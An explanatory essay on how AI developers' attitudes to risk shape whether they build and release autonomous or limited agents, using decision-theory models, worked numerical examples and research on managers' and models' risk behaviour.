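# How AI developers' attitudes to risk shape what they build and release

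## What a developer's attitude to risk is, and which decisions it affects

An AI developer is an organisation that trains an AI model or builds a product on one. It has to decide what to build and release before it knows what the consequences will be. The decision is hardest with agents, which are AI systems that can use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to carry out multi-step actions with little supervision. A chatbot gives information to a person, who decides whether to act on it, whereas an agent sends the email, moves the money or changes the code itself.

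Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release an agent that will very probably save its users a great deal of time and money, but has a small chance of seriously harming them or other people, say by wiping a hospital's records. Two developers with the same test results and the same aims may decide differently because they have different risk attitudes. A risk attitude is how much weight a decision-maker gives to the spread of possible outcomes, and to the worst of them, in addition to their average.

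### Bets with the same average

People usually judge an uncertain choice by its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses three bets to show what this average leaves out. In a small coin bet, heads wins 10 and tails loses 1. In a large coin bet, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. In a lottery with a million balls, one ball wins about 5.5 million and every other ball loses 1. All three have an expected value of 4.5 (for the small coin bet, half of 10 minus half of 1), but hardly anyone would treat them as the same. The payoffs measure value itself rather than money, so people's reluctance to take the riskier bets cannot come from the millionth dollar being worth less than the first.

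A risk-neutral decision-maker is indifferent between the three bets, and between any of them and a sure 4.5. A risk-averse one prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average, while a risk-seeking one prefers the gamble. Someone who is risk-averse might even take a sure 3 over the small coin bet. We can measure these attitudes with the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a decision-maker values as much as a given gamble. For the small coin bet, it is 4.5 if the person is risk-neutral, and less than 3 if the person prefers a sure 3 to the bet.

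The lottery separates two things that people may dislike, spread and the worst case. Its standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 5,500, against 5.5 for the small coin bet, but the most anyone can lose in either is 1. Somebody who dislikes spread will therefore mind the lottery, while somebody who fears the worst case will worry mostly about the large coin bet. Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on fear of the worst case, which an agent capable of serious damage is also likely to arouse. Two related attitudes are loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and ambiguity aversion, which means disliking gambles whose probabilities are unknown. Unlike a coin, a new kind of agent has no known odds, so some of what looks like a developer's fear of losses may be discomfort at not knowing the odds.

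Some decision theorists hold that only risk neutrality is rational, partly because whoever maximises expected value should do better in the long run. This argument is persuasive for the small coin bet, where a hundred tosses have an expected gain of 450, a standard deviation of 55 and almost no chance of an overall loss. A hundred tosses of the large coin bet have the same expected gain, but a standard deviation of about ten million and a 46 per cent chance of ending in ruinous debt. A developer that ships many small features is closer to the small bet, while one that stakes the company on a single, very autonomous agent may be closer to the large one.

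Most people are not risk-neutral. In experiments by the economists Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues summarise, between 56 and 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and at most 15 per cent were risk-seeking. These participants were choosing for themselves, though, and a company may not treat risk the way the people in it do.

### The developer's attitude, the agent's and the user's

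A developer's attitude to risk affects which AI agents exist and what they are allowed to do. It is easily confused with the attitude of the agent itself, which may prefer safe options or gambles when outcomes are uncertain, and with that of the user the agent acts for.

Researchers can measure the agent's attitude to risk directly. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a gamble that paid 20 game tokens or nothing at even odds and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They recorded the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble, known as its certainty equivalent. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 it was 7.57, well under the gamble's average of 10. For GPT-5.6 it was 9.49, which the researchers count as perfect neutrality on a scale of whole tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than GPT-5.6, especially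 when the tokens were for a person (7.98) rather than for the model itself (9.10). Researchers differ on how deep such leanings go. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), which tested models on navigation, medical triage and investment tasks, treats them as stable "risk personalities". Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models just calculate the expected value and pick the larger number.

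The user's attitude to risk is harder to determine than it may seem. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared written instructions with past choices as ways for people to convey their preferences to an AI agent that chooses for them under risk. An agent that had seen only two of a person's past choices matched that person's decisions as often as one that worked from their written instructions.

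A developer and its agent can have any combination of attitudes to risk. A risk-averse developer may sell a risk-neutral agent for booking restaurants, where little can go wrong, but refuse to sell any agent for running a power grid. A developer that is indifferent to risk may sell a risk-averse agent because its customers are risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues place the developer's attitude one level above the agent's, since a developer can itself be risk-averse or risk-seeking when choosing how much risk its agent should accept.

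### Caution that has other causes

A developer that holds an agent back is not necessarily risk-averse. To isolate the attitude, one has to keep everything else fixed, as Clatterbuck and colleagues do with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value a dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a mediocre restaurant. Both think they have about a 50 per cent chance of a table at the fashionable one, and both are certain of a table at the other. Nate takes his chances and Kate goes where she is sure to eat. They agree on the values and on the probabilities, so the difference lies in how they treat risk. (One could object that Kate simply values reliability more. The authors accept that one can fold risk attitudes into values in this way, but keep the two apart so as to examine each separately.)

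The same reasoning applies to a developer. In this invented example, with figures in millions of dollars, an agent has a 95 per cent chance of earning the developer 100 and a 5 per cent chance of costing it 1,000. A limited version would earn a sure 20. The agent's expected value is 95 less 50, or 45, so a risk-neutral developer releases it. A risk-averse developer with the same figures may sell the limited version.

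A risk-neutral developer might also hold the agent back, for example if it thought disaster was more likely. If it puts the chance of disaster at 8 per cent instead of 5, the expected value of releasing the agent drops to 12, and the limited version becomes the better choice. Nobody can estimate the failure rate of a new kind of agent that precisely, so two companies that seem to have different attitudes to risk may differ only in their estimates of the probability.

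Concern for outsiders can have the same effect, even when developers are not risk-averse. Suppose the disaster would also cause 1,000 of external harm, meaning harm to people outside the developer that the developer does not pay for. A developer that counts this harm as its own gets an expected value of minus 5, while one that ignores it still gets 45.

The last reason is that the developer may want to wait for information. If six months of testing would show for certain whether the disaster was coming, and the delay reduced the expected value by 10, the developer could release the full agent in the 95 per cent of cases where the tests came back clean and the limited version in the rest. That plan has an expected value of 86, almost twice that of releasing at once. Waiting is worse than releasing at once if the delay reduces the expected value by more than 51, or if the tests can't give any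 information about whether the disaster is coming.

These motives look alike from outside, because each leads the developer to keep the full agent in the laboratory. One way to tell them apart is to see what changes the developer's mind. Good test results should make a developer that feared a high chance of disaster more willing to release the agent, and should end the delay for one that was waiting to learn more. Insurance against its own losses should reassure a risk-averse developer, but not one that worries about harm to outsiders. Companies probably have several of these motives at once, and may not know how much each one matters.

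An experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues shows how easily an observer can misread a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. They offered models either a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or an even chance of 80 or 10, an average of 45. Claude Opus 5 took the 14. On the numbers alone, that is extreme risk aversion. But the model's written explanation included a point about values, that independence was not worth having for its own sake, and an estimate of danger, that the mention of possible errors was evidence of an unreliable arrangement. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect what produced the choice, so the case proves little about the model. It does show that a low certainty equivalent (the smallest guaranteed amount accepted in place of a gamble) cannot by itself establish risk aversion.

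### The decisions at stake

A developer's attitude to risk can affect four kinds of decision. The earliest is whether to train a model with a given capability at all. The developer commits money to training before it knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Caution at this stage is the hardest kind to observe, because outsiders have very little to examine when a developer decides not to train a capability.

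Developers also decide how much autonomy an agent has, meaning how much it may do without a person's approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and describe five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their running example, a user wants help researching the economic impact of generative AI, and the model and its tools are the same at every level. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent offers search terms and summaries. At the middle level, the agent draws up the plan and carries it out, consulting the user on direction.

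A developer can keep a capability in a system but restrict its use, which makes the system somewhat less useful. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM staff who build agents and found that they often reduced risk by restricting the features that made the agents useful. One agent had to ask for confirmation before running a delete command, and another that had been flexible was changed to follow a predefined workflow. Twelve of the 35 described a trade-off between reducing risk and getting good performance.

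The developer also decides whether to release a model, and to whom. Restricted release is an option between full release and none, and means giving a capability only to selected users, or to the public in a reduced form. This can limit both how many people might misuse the capability and how many benefit from it.

Finally, the developer decides whether its own staff and systems may use the model, whether or not it is released. A company might withhold an agent from the public out of caution but still use it to work on its own software. The company then gets the benefit itself, but withholding the release doesn't remove the risk, because an agent with access to the company's systems can still do damage there or reach beyond them. Some developers settle parts of these decisions in advance through a safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before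 training, internal use or release continues.

### The 2024 report

Clatterbuck and colleagues set out the question of the developer's own attitude to risk in a 2024 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. OpenAI, itself a developer, funded the work through a grant programme. In its call for proposals, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), OpenAI sought research on questions including which behaviours agents should have by default and when a person should have to approve an action. The call followed a white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues described agents as likely to be broadly useful but also as a source of harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues remark that the white paper does not explicitly address attitudes to risk.

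The report by Clatterbuck and colleagues consists of three papers, on users, on developers, and on the technical problem of fitting an agent to a person's attitude to risk. The claim about risk-averse developers is in section 6.3 of the second paper. Its premise is that a developer cannot match every user's attitude exactly, so some users will get an agent more cautious than they are and others will get a more daring one. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that when we decide for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but leaves out the harm of depriving them of gains. They think a client has grounds to complain about an overcautious financial planner, who makes the client less likely to lose money but also takes away a chance at something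 valuable.

They argue that a developer who gives the loss more weight than the missed gain is already strongly risk-averse. The choice then depends on the developer's own preferences. They write that risk-averse developers "may want to forego chances at creating AI agents" of greater potential value to users, to make sure that the agents do not cause those users losses.

This claim is conditional and does not assert that developers are in fact risk-averse. It concerns only losses to users. Section 7 of the same paper treats harm to outsiders as a matter of moral duty. It covers deliberate misuse, agents that use reckless means to reach a harmless end (such as a self-driving car that speeds to get its passenger somewhere on time), and slower damage such as growing inequality or the concentration of decisions in a few companies' models.

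The developer's attitude to risk should count because the developer bears part of the legal, moral and reputational responsibility for what its agents do (Section 9). An agent's actions are the joint work of the agent and the people who direct, design and supervise it. The developer therefore has reasons to guide and limit the risks its agents take. How far it does so depends on its own attitude to risk, for instance on how it weighs greater user satisfaction against the chance that reckless users will misuse the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues find it "exceedingly plausible" that a proper arrangement would respect the developer's risk attitude as well as the user's.

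## How risk aversion changes the choice between a limited agent and an autonomous one

Suppose a developer can build one of two agents to handle a business's invoices. The limited agent prepares payments for a person to approve. The autonomous agent makes the payments itself, which is worth more to customers, but a fault could send out thousands of wrong payments before anyone noticed. Suppose also that the limited agent is certain to earn the developer $100 million, while the autonomous agent has a 90% chance of earning $300 million and a 10% chance of losing $500 million. The autonomous agent's expected value is $270 million less $50 million, or $220 million, so a risk-neutral developer builds it.

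Whether a risk-averse developer makes the same choice depends on how risk-averse it is, and in what way. Decision theorists model risk aversion by changing either how much each outcome is worth to the decision-maker or how much weight it gets.

### Changing what the money is worth

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the decision-maker values it. The rational choice is the option with the highest average utility. In this theory, a company is risk-averse about money if each extra million is worth less to it than the one before, so losing 500 million lowers its utility more than gaining 500 million raises it.

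For companies, decision analysts often use exponential utility, which has a single setting, the risk tolerance R. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, explains R with an approximation from the decision analyst Ronald Howard: it is the amount at which a company would be indifferent between doing nothing and a coin flip that wins R or loses half of R. A company with a larger R is closer to risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent (CE) of a gamble is then

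CE = −R × ln( sum of p × exp(−x/R) )

where x is each possible payoff, p is its probability, ln is the natural logarithm and exp(−x/R) is the number e raised to the power −x/R.

With R at 500, the success contributes 0.9 × exp(−0.6), or 0.494, and the accident contributes 0.1 × exp(1), or 0.272. The sum is 0.766, its logarithm is −0.267, and multiplying by −500 gives a certainty equivalent of about 133. This is more than the sure 100, so the developer still builds the autonomous agent. With R at 250, the accident's contribution rises to 0.739 and the certainty equivalent falls to about −2, so that developer would rather build nothing than build the autonomous agent.

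| Risk tolerance R | Certainty equivalent of the autonomous agent | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 217 | autonomous |
| 1,000 | 184 | autonomous |
| 500 | 133 | autonomous |
| 394 | 100 | indifferent |
| 250 | −2 | limited |

A popular shortcut for this calculation is to subtract the variance divided by 2R from the expected value. Smith gives it as an approximation for small gambles. The autonomous agent has a standard deviation of 240, so its variance is 57,600, and with R at 250 the shortcut gives 105. A developer relying on it would build the autonomous agent, even though the full formula puts that agent's value below zero. The shortcut fails because unexpected gains raise the variance as much as unexpected losses of the same size, while most of the danger here is in one large loss.

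The choice therefore depends on R, and it isn't obvious what R should be. Smith reports two rules of thumb. Howard found in interviews with top executives that their companies' risk tolerance was typically about one-sixth of the book value of equity. Two of his associates suggested one-fifth of the market value of equity. By the second rule, a company worth 1,250 has an R of 250 and builds the limited agent.

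Smith argues that these figures are far too low for a company that acts for its shareholders. Take a shareholder with a personal risk tolerance of $100,000 who has $10,000 invested in a company worth $10 billion. This person bears a millionth of whatever the company wins or loses, and would therefore want the company to behave as if its risk tolerance were a million times larger than theirs, or $100 billion. Smith concludes that if shareholders keep no more than about 5 per cent of their wealth in the company, its risk tolerance should be at least as large as its whole market value. For the company worth 1,250, that raises the autonomous agent's certainty equivalent from −2 to 193 and reverses the decision. (The lower figures are closer to what would suit a manager whose entire wealth is tied up in the company.)

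Smith's argument assumes that the company's risks are independent of everything else its shareholders own. This may not hold for AI agents, because a serious accident at one developer could also reduce the value of other developers. The argument also assumes that the payoffs already include the costs of financial distress, such as expensive borrowing, lost staff and a damaged reputation. These costs can make a risk-neutral company look risk-averse. If the accident caused a direct loss of 500 and distress costs of more than 1,200, the autonomous agent's expected value would fall below 100, and a risk-neutral developer would build the limited one. Smith cites an analysis suggesting that distress costs are probably too small to explain the low risk tolerances that companies report.

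### Changing the weight of the worst outcome

Someone may play safe because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, or because they are reluctant to give up a guaranteed outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than a cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last, but needs a very good prospect before giving up a guaranteed one. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, and expected utility theory has to describe them in the same way despite their different reasons. A developer might likewise have plenty of uses for another 300 million and still be unwilling to gamble for it.

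Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, represents the second kind of caution separately. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. The philosopher Brad Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, calls this a "worst-case-up recipe". With only two outcomes, the rule is

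value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where p is the probability of the best outcome and r is the decision-maker's risk function. If r(p) is simply p, the result is the ordinary expected value: −500 plus 0.9 × 800, or 220. A risk-averse decision-maker has a convex function, such as p², which gives proportionally less weight to a benefit the less likely it is.

With r(p) = p², the weight on the gain of 800 is 0.81 and the autonomous agent is worth 148, compared with 100 for the limited agent, so the developer still builds the autonomous one. With r(p) = p³, the weight falls to 0.729 and the value to 83, so the developer builds the limited agent instead. Squaring the probability has a larger effect when success is less certain. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply the same squared function to a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. Its expected value is 50, but its risk-weighted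 value is −25.

The two kinds of risk aversion can lead to different choices when the stakes are smaller. Suppose every payoff in the example were a tenth as large, as it might be in a pilot for a few customers. The developer with exponential utility and an R of 250 now values the autonomous agent at 21, against 10 for the limited one, and builds it. The developer with r(p) = p³ values it at 8.3 and still refuses, because its probability weights haven't changed. A smaller trial could persuade the first developer but not the second. A third approach, by Bottomley and Williamson, puts the extra weight on bad payoffs rather than on probabilities. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, this makes the decision-maker more tolerant of risk when the stakes are small.

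Loss aversion can push a developer towards either agent, depending on what the developer counts as a loss. In prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point. If the reference point is zero, our developer would have to count each dollar lost as 3.4 dollars before the limited agent looked as good as the autonomous one. But if management has already promised investors 300, the limited agent is certain to fall 200 short, while the autonomous agent has a one-in-ten chance of falling 800 short, an average shortfall of 80. The developer then prefers the autonomous agent however heavily it weighs each dollar of shortfall.

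### Counting other people's losses and gains

So far, the calculation has included only the developer's own money. Suppose an accident would also cause 2,000 of external harm, for instance by leaving suppliers unpaid and bankrupting some of them. That would reduce the autonomous agent's expected value by 200, to 20, so a risk-neutral decision-maker who counts harm to outsiders would prefer the limited agent. The choice would change at an external harm of 1,200.

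This calculation leaves out users' gains. Suppose that users gain 400, beyond what they pay, if the autonomous agent works, and 100 from the limited one. The autonomous agent is now worth 380 on average (20 plus 360) and the limited agent 200, so the same risk-neutral decision-maker builds the autonomous one. Counting outsiders' losses but not users' gains would have led to choosing the limited agent, which is worth 180 less on average.

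Counting the outcomes for everyone else also makes the choice more sensitive to risk aversion. The autonomous agent now produces either a total gain of 700 or a total loss of 2,500. With r(p) = p², it is worth 92, compared with 200 for the limited agent, although it was worth more than the limited agent under the same risk function when only the developer's money counted. The expected advantage of autonomy has grown from 120 to 180, but the worst case has become five times worse. A moderately risk-averse developer could therefore release the agent if it counted only its own money and withhold it if it counted everyone. More concern for others does not always make a developer more cautious, but it means that less risk aversion is enough to change the choice.

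### Waiting before an irreversible decision

The developer could also test the autonomous agent before releasing it. Counting only the developer's own payoffs, a perfect test would let it earn 300 from the autonomous agent in nine cases out of ten and 100 from the limited agent in the tenth, an average of 280. If the test and the delay together cost 20, testing first is worth 260, compared with 220 for releasing the autonomous agent at once. A risk-neutral developer would therefore test first, and would pay up to 60 for the test and delay combined.

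Real tests miss some accidents but can still be worth running. If the test costs 20 and never raises a false alarm, it is worth running as long as it catches more than one in three of the accidents that would otherwise happen.

The economists Arrow and Fisher described this reason for delay in 1974, when they studied whether to develop an area of wilderness whose value was not yet known. Development could be postponed but not undone. They showed that even a risk-neutral decision-maker should place extra value on leaving the land alone if there was a chance of learning more. The OECD defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Investment theorists later found a similar value in postponing expensive projects, and *Investment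 Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examined how the two ideas were related.

Irreversibility matters because releasing an agent also tests it. Suppose the developer could withdraw the autonomous agent at the first sign of trouble, having lost only 50, and then sell the limited version for 100. A bad release would leave the developer 50 ahead, and releasing at once would be worth 275, more than the 260 from testing first. With these figures, testing first is the better choice only if a failed release would leave the developer more than 100 worse off than when it started. A developer can easily undo some releases, such as a feature that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or recover money that its agent has sent to a fraudster who has disappeared.

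Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. People who would have benefited during the delay lose that benefit for good, and customers who sign with a competitor may not return. If such losses bring the total loss from delay above 60, releasing at once is better, even when a perfect test is available.

A refusal or a delay therefore does not by itself show that a developer is risk-averse, because a higher estimate of the danger can lead to the same decision. A developer with r(p) = p³ that puts the chance of an accident at 10 per cent gives the agent the same value, 83, as a risk-neutral developer that puts it at 27.1 per cent.

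In principle, a different kind of bet could distinguish the risk-neutral pessimist from the risk-averse developer, though few developers will ever reveal their beliefs this way. The bet is a contract that pays 100 if a rival's identical agent has the accident. The pessimist would pay up to 27 for it. The risk-averse developer would pay almost nothing (0.1), because the accident is now the unlikely good outcome, which gets very little weight.

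### Whether this kind of caution is rational

Expected utility theory allows a developer to have a low risk tolerance. The dispute is about the kind of caution Buchak defends, which remains even after the utilities fully reflect how much each outcome matters. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her book *Risk and Rationality*, she offers a rival account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. If she is right, a developer can refuse the autonomous agent out of such caution without making any mistake, whereas on the orthodox view it would be failing to pursue its own aims consistently.

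Much of the case for Buchak's view comes from choices that seem sensible but do not fit any utility function. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Both choices are about whether to swap an 11 per cent chance of $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. The remaining 89 per cent is the same either way, so according to expected utility theory it should not affect the choice. Yet most people make the swap when they would probably win nothing anyway, but not when it means risking a certain $1 million. The function r(p) = p³, which led our developer to build the limited agent, produces both preferences.

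Suppose an expected utility maximiser would turn down a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100, however rich they were. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that this person must also turn down a coin flip that could lose them $1,000, no matter how much they could win. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something other than the diminishing value of money must explain why people refuse small gambles. Buchak's explanation, as *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) puts it, is that an improvement in any possible outcome must "contribute positively" to the value of a gamble, "but not necessarily in direct proportion to its probability."

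Defenders of the orthodox view can reply that these examples describe the outcomes too crudely. Getting nothing after giving up a guaranteed million is worse than simply getting nothing, because it comes with regret. Once the description includes the regret, the choices fit expected utility theory. But the theory may then become trivial, as Buchak notes in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If a theorist can always add another feeling to the outcome, no choice could count as irrational.

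The most practical objection to Buchak's theory is that it can make people avoid free information. In the invoice agent example, the developer with r(p) = p² values the autonomous agent at 148 and plans to release it. Someone then offers a free but weak test. Half the time it gives a warning, which raises the chance of an accident to 15 per cent, and half the time it gives the all-clear, which lowers it to 5 per cent. After a warning, the developer would value the autonomous agent at only 78 and switch to the limited one. Before the test, the developer therefore faces a 2.5 per cent chance of losing 500, a 50 per cent chance of earning 100 and a 47.5 per cent chance of earning 300. The developer values that prospect at 115.5, less than the 148 from releasing the autonomous agent untested, and so would rather not run the test.

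The developer is also inconsistent over time. Before the test, it wants to release the agent whatever the result, but it knows that a warning would change its mind. An expected utility maximiser, however risk-averse, never has this problem, because it can always ignore free information, so having that information cannot make its prospects worse.

Defenders of risk-weighted theories either deny that the theories have such consequences or accept the consequences as harmless. Calling them harmless may be persuasive for someone choosing how to spend an evening, but it is harder to accept for a company that sells agents, because other people depend on its safety tests. A developer could avoid the inconsistency by committing beforehand to a response to each test result. In this example, however, it would be committing to release the agent even after a warning.

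### Where the models fail

All of these calculations assume that the developer knows the chance of an accident. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely than red. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but in each case people prefer the bet with known odds.

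Suppose the developer of the invoice agent knows only that the chance of an accident is between 2 and 30 per cent. The autonomous agent's expected value then ranges from 284 down to 60, and it falls below the limited agent's once the chance of an accident exceeds 25 per cent. Under a rule called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), the developer compares the options by their lowest expected values in the range, and so builds the limited agent. A less cautious rule uses a weighted average of the lowest expected value and the expected value at the developer's best estimate. If that estimate is still 10 per cent, the developer builds the autonomous agent as long as the value at the best estimate gets more than a quarter of the weight. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is more permissive. It allows any option that has the highest expected value at some probability in the range, which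 here includes both agents.

A weakness of Γ-maximin within a company is that it counts only the most pessimistic credible estimate. People can block a release by making a higher accident rate seem credible, or secure one by getting that estimate rejected. They then argue about which estimates the developer should take seriously rather than what it should do.

The models also become unreliable when the worst outcome is extreme. Suppose an accident has a one in a thousand chance of happening but would cost 5,000. The expected value of the autonomous agent is about 295. With exponential utility and an R of 500, however, its certainty equivalent is about −1,558, because the formula multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss of utility. If the company is worth only 1,000, its owners can lose no more than that, and the certainty equivalent based on their losses alone rises to 294. The danger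 to the world is the same, but the company's bankruptcy passes most of the loss to others. A bankrupt company also cannot make up the loss on later bets, so long-run averages no longer help justify taking the risk.

When the possible harm has no upper limit, expected value may not help a developer choose between the agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the St Petersburg paradox, which dates from 1713 and concerns a game with an infinite expected prize. Harm can have the same structure. If there is a one-half chance of a harm of 2, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8 and so on without end, each possibility adds 1 to the expected harm, so the total is infinite. If the limited agent also had some chance of causing harm that followed this pattern, both agents would have infinite expected harm, and the developer could not use expected harm to choose between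 them. The philosopher Mark Colyvan suggests comparing the options one possible situation at a time and averaging the differences. The developer would then consider only the extra harm that autonomy causes, which may be finite.

Other philosophers propose ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. This is risky for software that acts many times. If each payment carries an independent one-in-ten-million chance of disaster, an agent that makes ten million payments has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. Whether the probability is small enough to ignore therefore depends on whether the developer considers one payment or the whole release.

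By contrast, Easwaran extends Buchak's theory so that the worst outcome can have infinite weight. With that weight, the developer would prefer the limited agent even if the chance of an accident were one in a billion and success would earn far more than 300. This rule avoids the problem of very small probabilities by making their size irrelevant, but the developer must know the worst thing each agent could do. For a new kind of agent, that may be harder to establish than the probability of an accident.

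## How managers, owners and staff form a company's attitude to risk

A company's attitude to risk comes from its owners, managers and staff, who stand to gain and lose different things. Economists usually begin with the owners. Smith argued that owners with only a little of their wealth in a company should want it to be close to risk-neutral. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) argue that managers should therefore ignore the spread of outcomes in almost every decision and choose whatever is best on average.

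### Many bets instead of one

A company also makes many bets, and these tend to average out. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would turn it down, but more of them would accept a hundred such flips. The average gain is $125 a flip, or $12,500 over a hundred flips. (Clatterbuck and colleagues give $250 a flip, apparently because they did not halve the difference.) A player would lose money overall only with 42 heads or fewer, and the chance of that is about 7 per cent. Over a thousand flips, the chance of an overall loss is about three in a million. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that even cautious people may start to act as if they were risk-neutral if agents let them repeat important choices far more often than they can now.

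Averaging works only if the bets are independent. Someone who places all hundred bets on the same flip has an even chance of losing $75,000. An AI developer may be closer to this position than a company that makes a hundred unrelated products, because it often sells one model in many forms, and a flaw in the model can appear in all of them at once. Rabin and Bazerman make the same exception for insurers, who are right to buy protection against a hurricane that would damage thousands of the houses they cover.

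Repeating a gamble also does not help a company if the first loss would bankrupt it. Rabin and Bazerman accept "a small amount of risk aversion" when a company's survival is at stake. They treat even this as a concession to managers, since shareholders with many investments could bear the loss.

However, investors with widely diversified holdings also own the companies that an AI accident would damage. In the example of the invoice agents, a risk-neutral decision-maker who counted the harm to suppliers preferred the limited agent. Shareholders who also own those suppliers would make the same choice out of self-interest, because they would bear the suppliers' losses, which don't appear in the developer's accounts.

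### Why managers are more cautious than owners

In a 2012 survey, the consultancy McKinsey described to 1,500 managers a $100 million investment that might return $400 million over three years or lose everything in the first year, and asked what chance of total loss they would accept at most. A risk-neutral manager would accept up to 75 per cent, because a one-in-four chance of $400 million is worth $100 million. The managers surveyed would accept only 18 per cent, according to Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?*, which summarises an article by two of the researchers and their co-authors. Only 9 per cent of the managers would accept a chance of 40 per cent or more.

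With an 18 per cent chance of loss, the project still makes an average profit of $228 million. A manager who refuses anything riskier is in effect weighing each dollar lost as heavily as almost 14 dollars gained. That is far more than ordinary loss aversion. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* describes a typical risk-averse manager who would put $50 million into a project with even odds only if success paid almost $170 million, a gain of about 2.4 dollars for each dollar at risk.

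The managers in the survey may have had an idea of what failure rate was respectable, and not weighed gains against losses at all. This would fit the conclusion of March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability. Fear for the company's survival is a poor explanation for their caution, because the managers were just as cautious when the investment was $10 million and the possible return $40 million.

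McKinsey attributes much of this caution to loss aversion combined with narrow framing, which means judging each gamble as if it were the only one. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson reported that a colleague had refused a coin flip that would win $200 or lose $100, but had offered to take a hundred such flips. Rabin and Bazerman point out that the colleague already faced a lifetime of risky choices, and so had no reason to treat this one separately.

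People also misjudge the combined risk of many gambles. In an experiment by the economists Benartzi and Thaler, undergraduates could play 150 gambles for real money, with about a 1 in 300 chance of losing money overall. On average they estimated that chance at 1 in 4, and only 49 per cent agreed to play. When the researchers showed them a picture of the possible totals, 90 per cent agreed.

A manager can understand this and still have good reason to be cautious, because employers often judge managers on single projects. Suppose ten managers each have a project that costs 100 and has an even chance of returning 400. If the projects are independent, the company's expected profit from all ten is 1,000, and its chance of losing money is only about 5 per cent. But each manager's own project has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If they are like the managers in the survey, most of the ten will turn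 their projects down. McKinsey contrasts this with oil and gas exploration, where companies base executives' rewards on the results of many wells (as many as 20 at one company) and executives are closer to risk-neutral.

The survey researchers compared the investments that managers at one successful company made in a year with those its chief executive would have preferred. They calculated that the managers' caution had cost the company 32 per cent of the possible value. This is only one company, and the calculation assumes that the chief executive's attitude to risk is the right one.

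A company can be cautious in one department and reckless in another. Rabin and Bazerman describe an executive who makes two decisions in one morning. The executive chooses an even chance of $64 million or $78 million over a sure $70 million, then rejects a project with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. Together, these decisions leave the company with an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. The opposite decisions would have given it an even chance of $64 million or $80 million, so the company gave up a possible $2 million without reducing its risk of ending up with only $64 million. An AI developer could do the same if its product team gambled on an ambitious agent while its lawyers blocked a modest feature with better odds.

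Senior executives' own attitudes to risk also affect their companies' decisions. *A View Inside Corporate Risk Management* is a survey of the managers who decide how much their companies hedge, meaning how much they pay to offset possible losses, such as those from changes in exchange rates. Executives' personal risk aversion, combined with other traits, played a key role in these decisions. Risk-averse executives were also more likely to estimate their companies' exposure with statistical models that give extreme outcomes a higher probability. Their attitude to risk may therefore influence their estimate of the danger, which makes the two harder to separate.

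### What pushes companies towards risk

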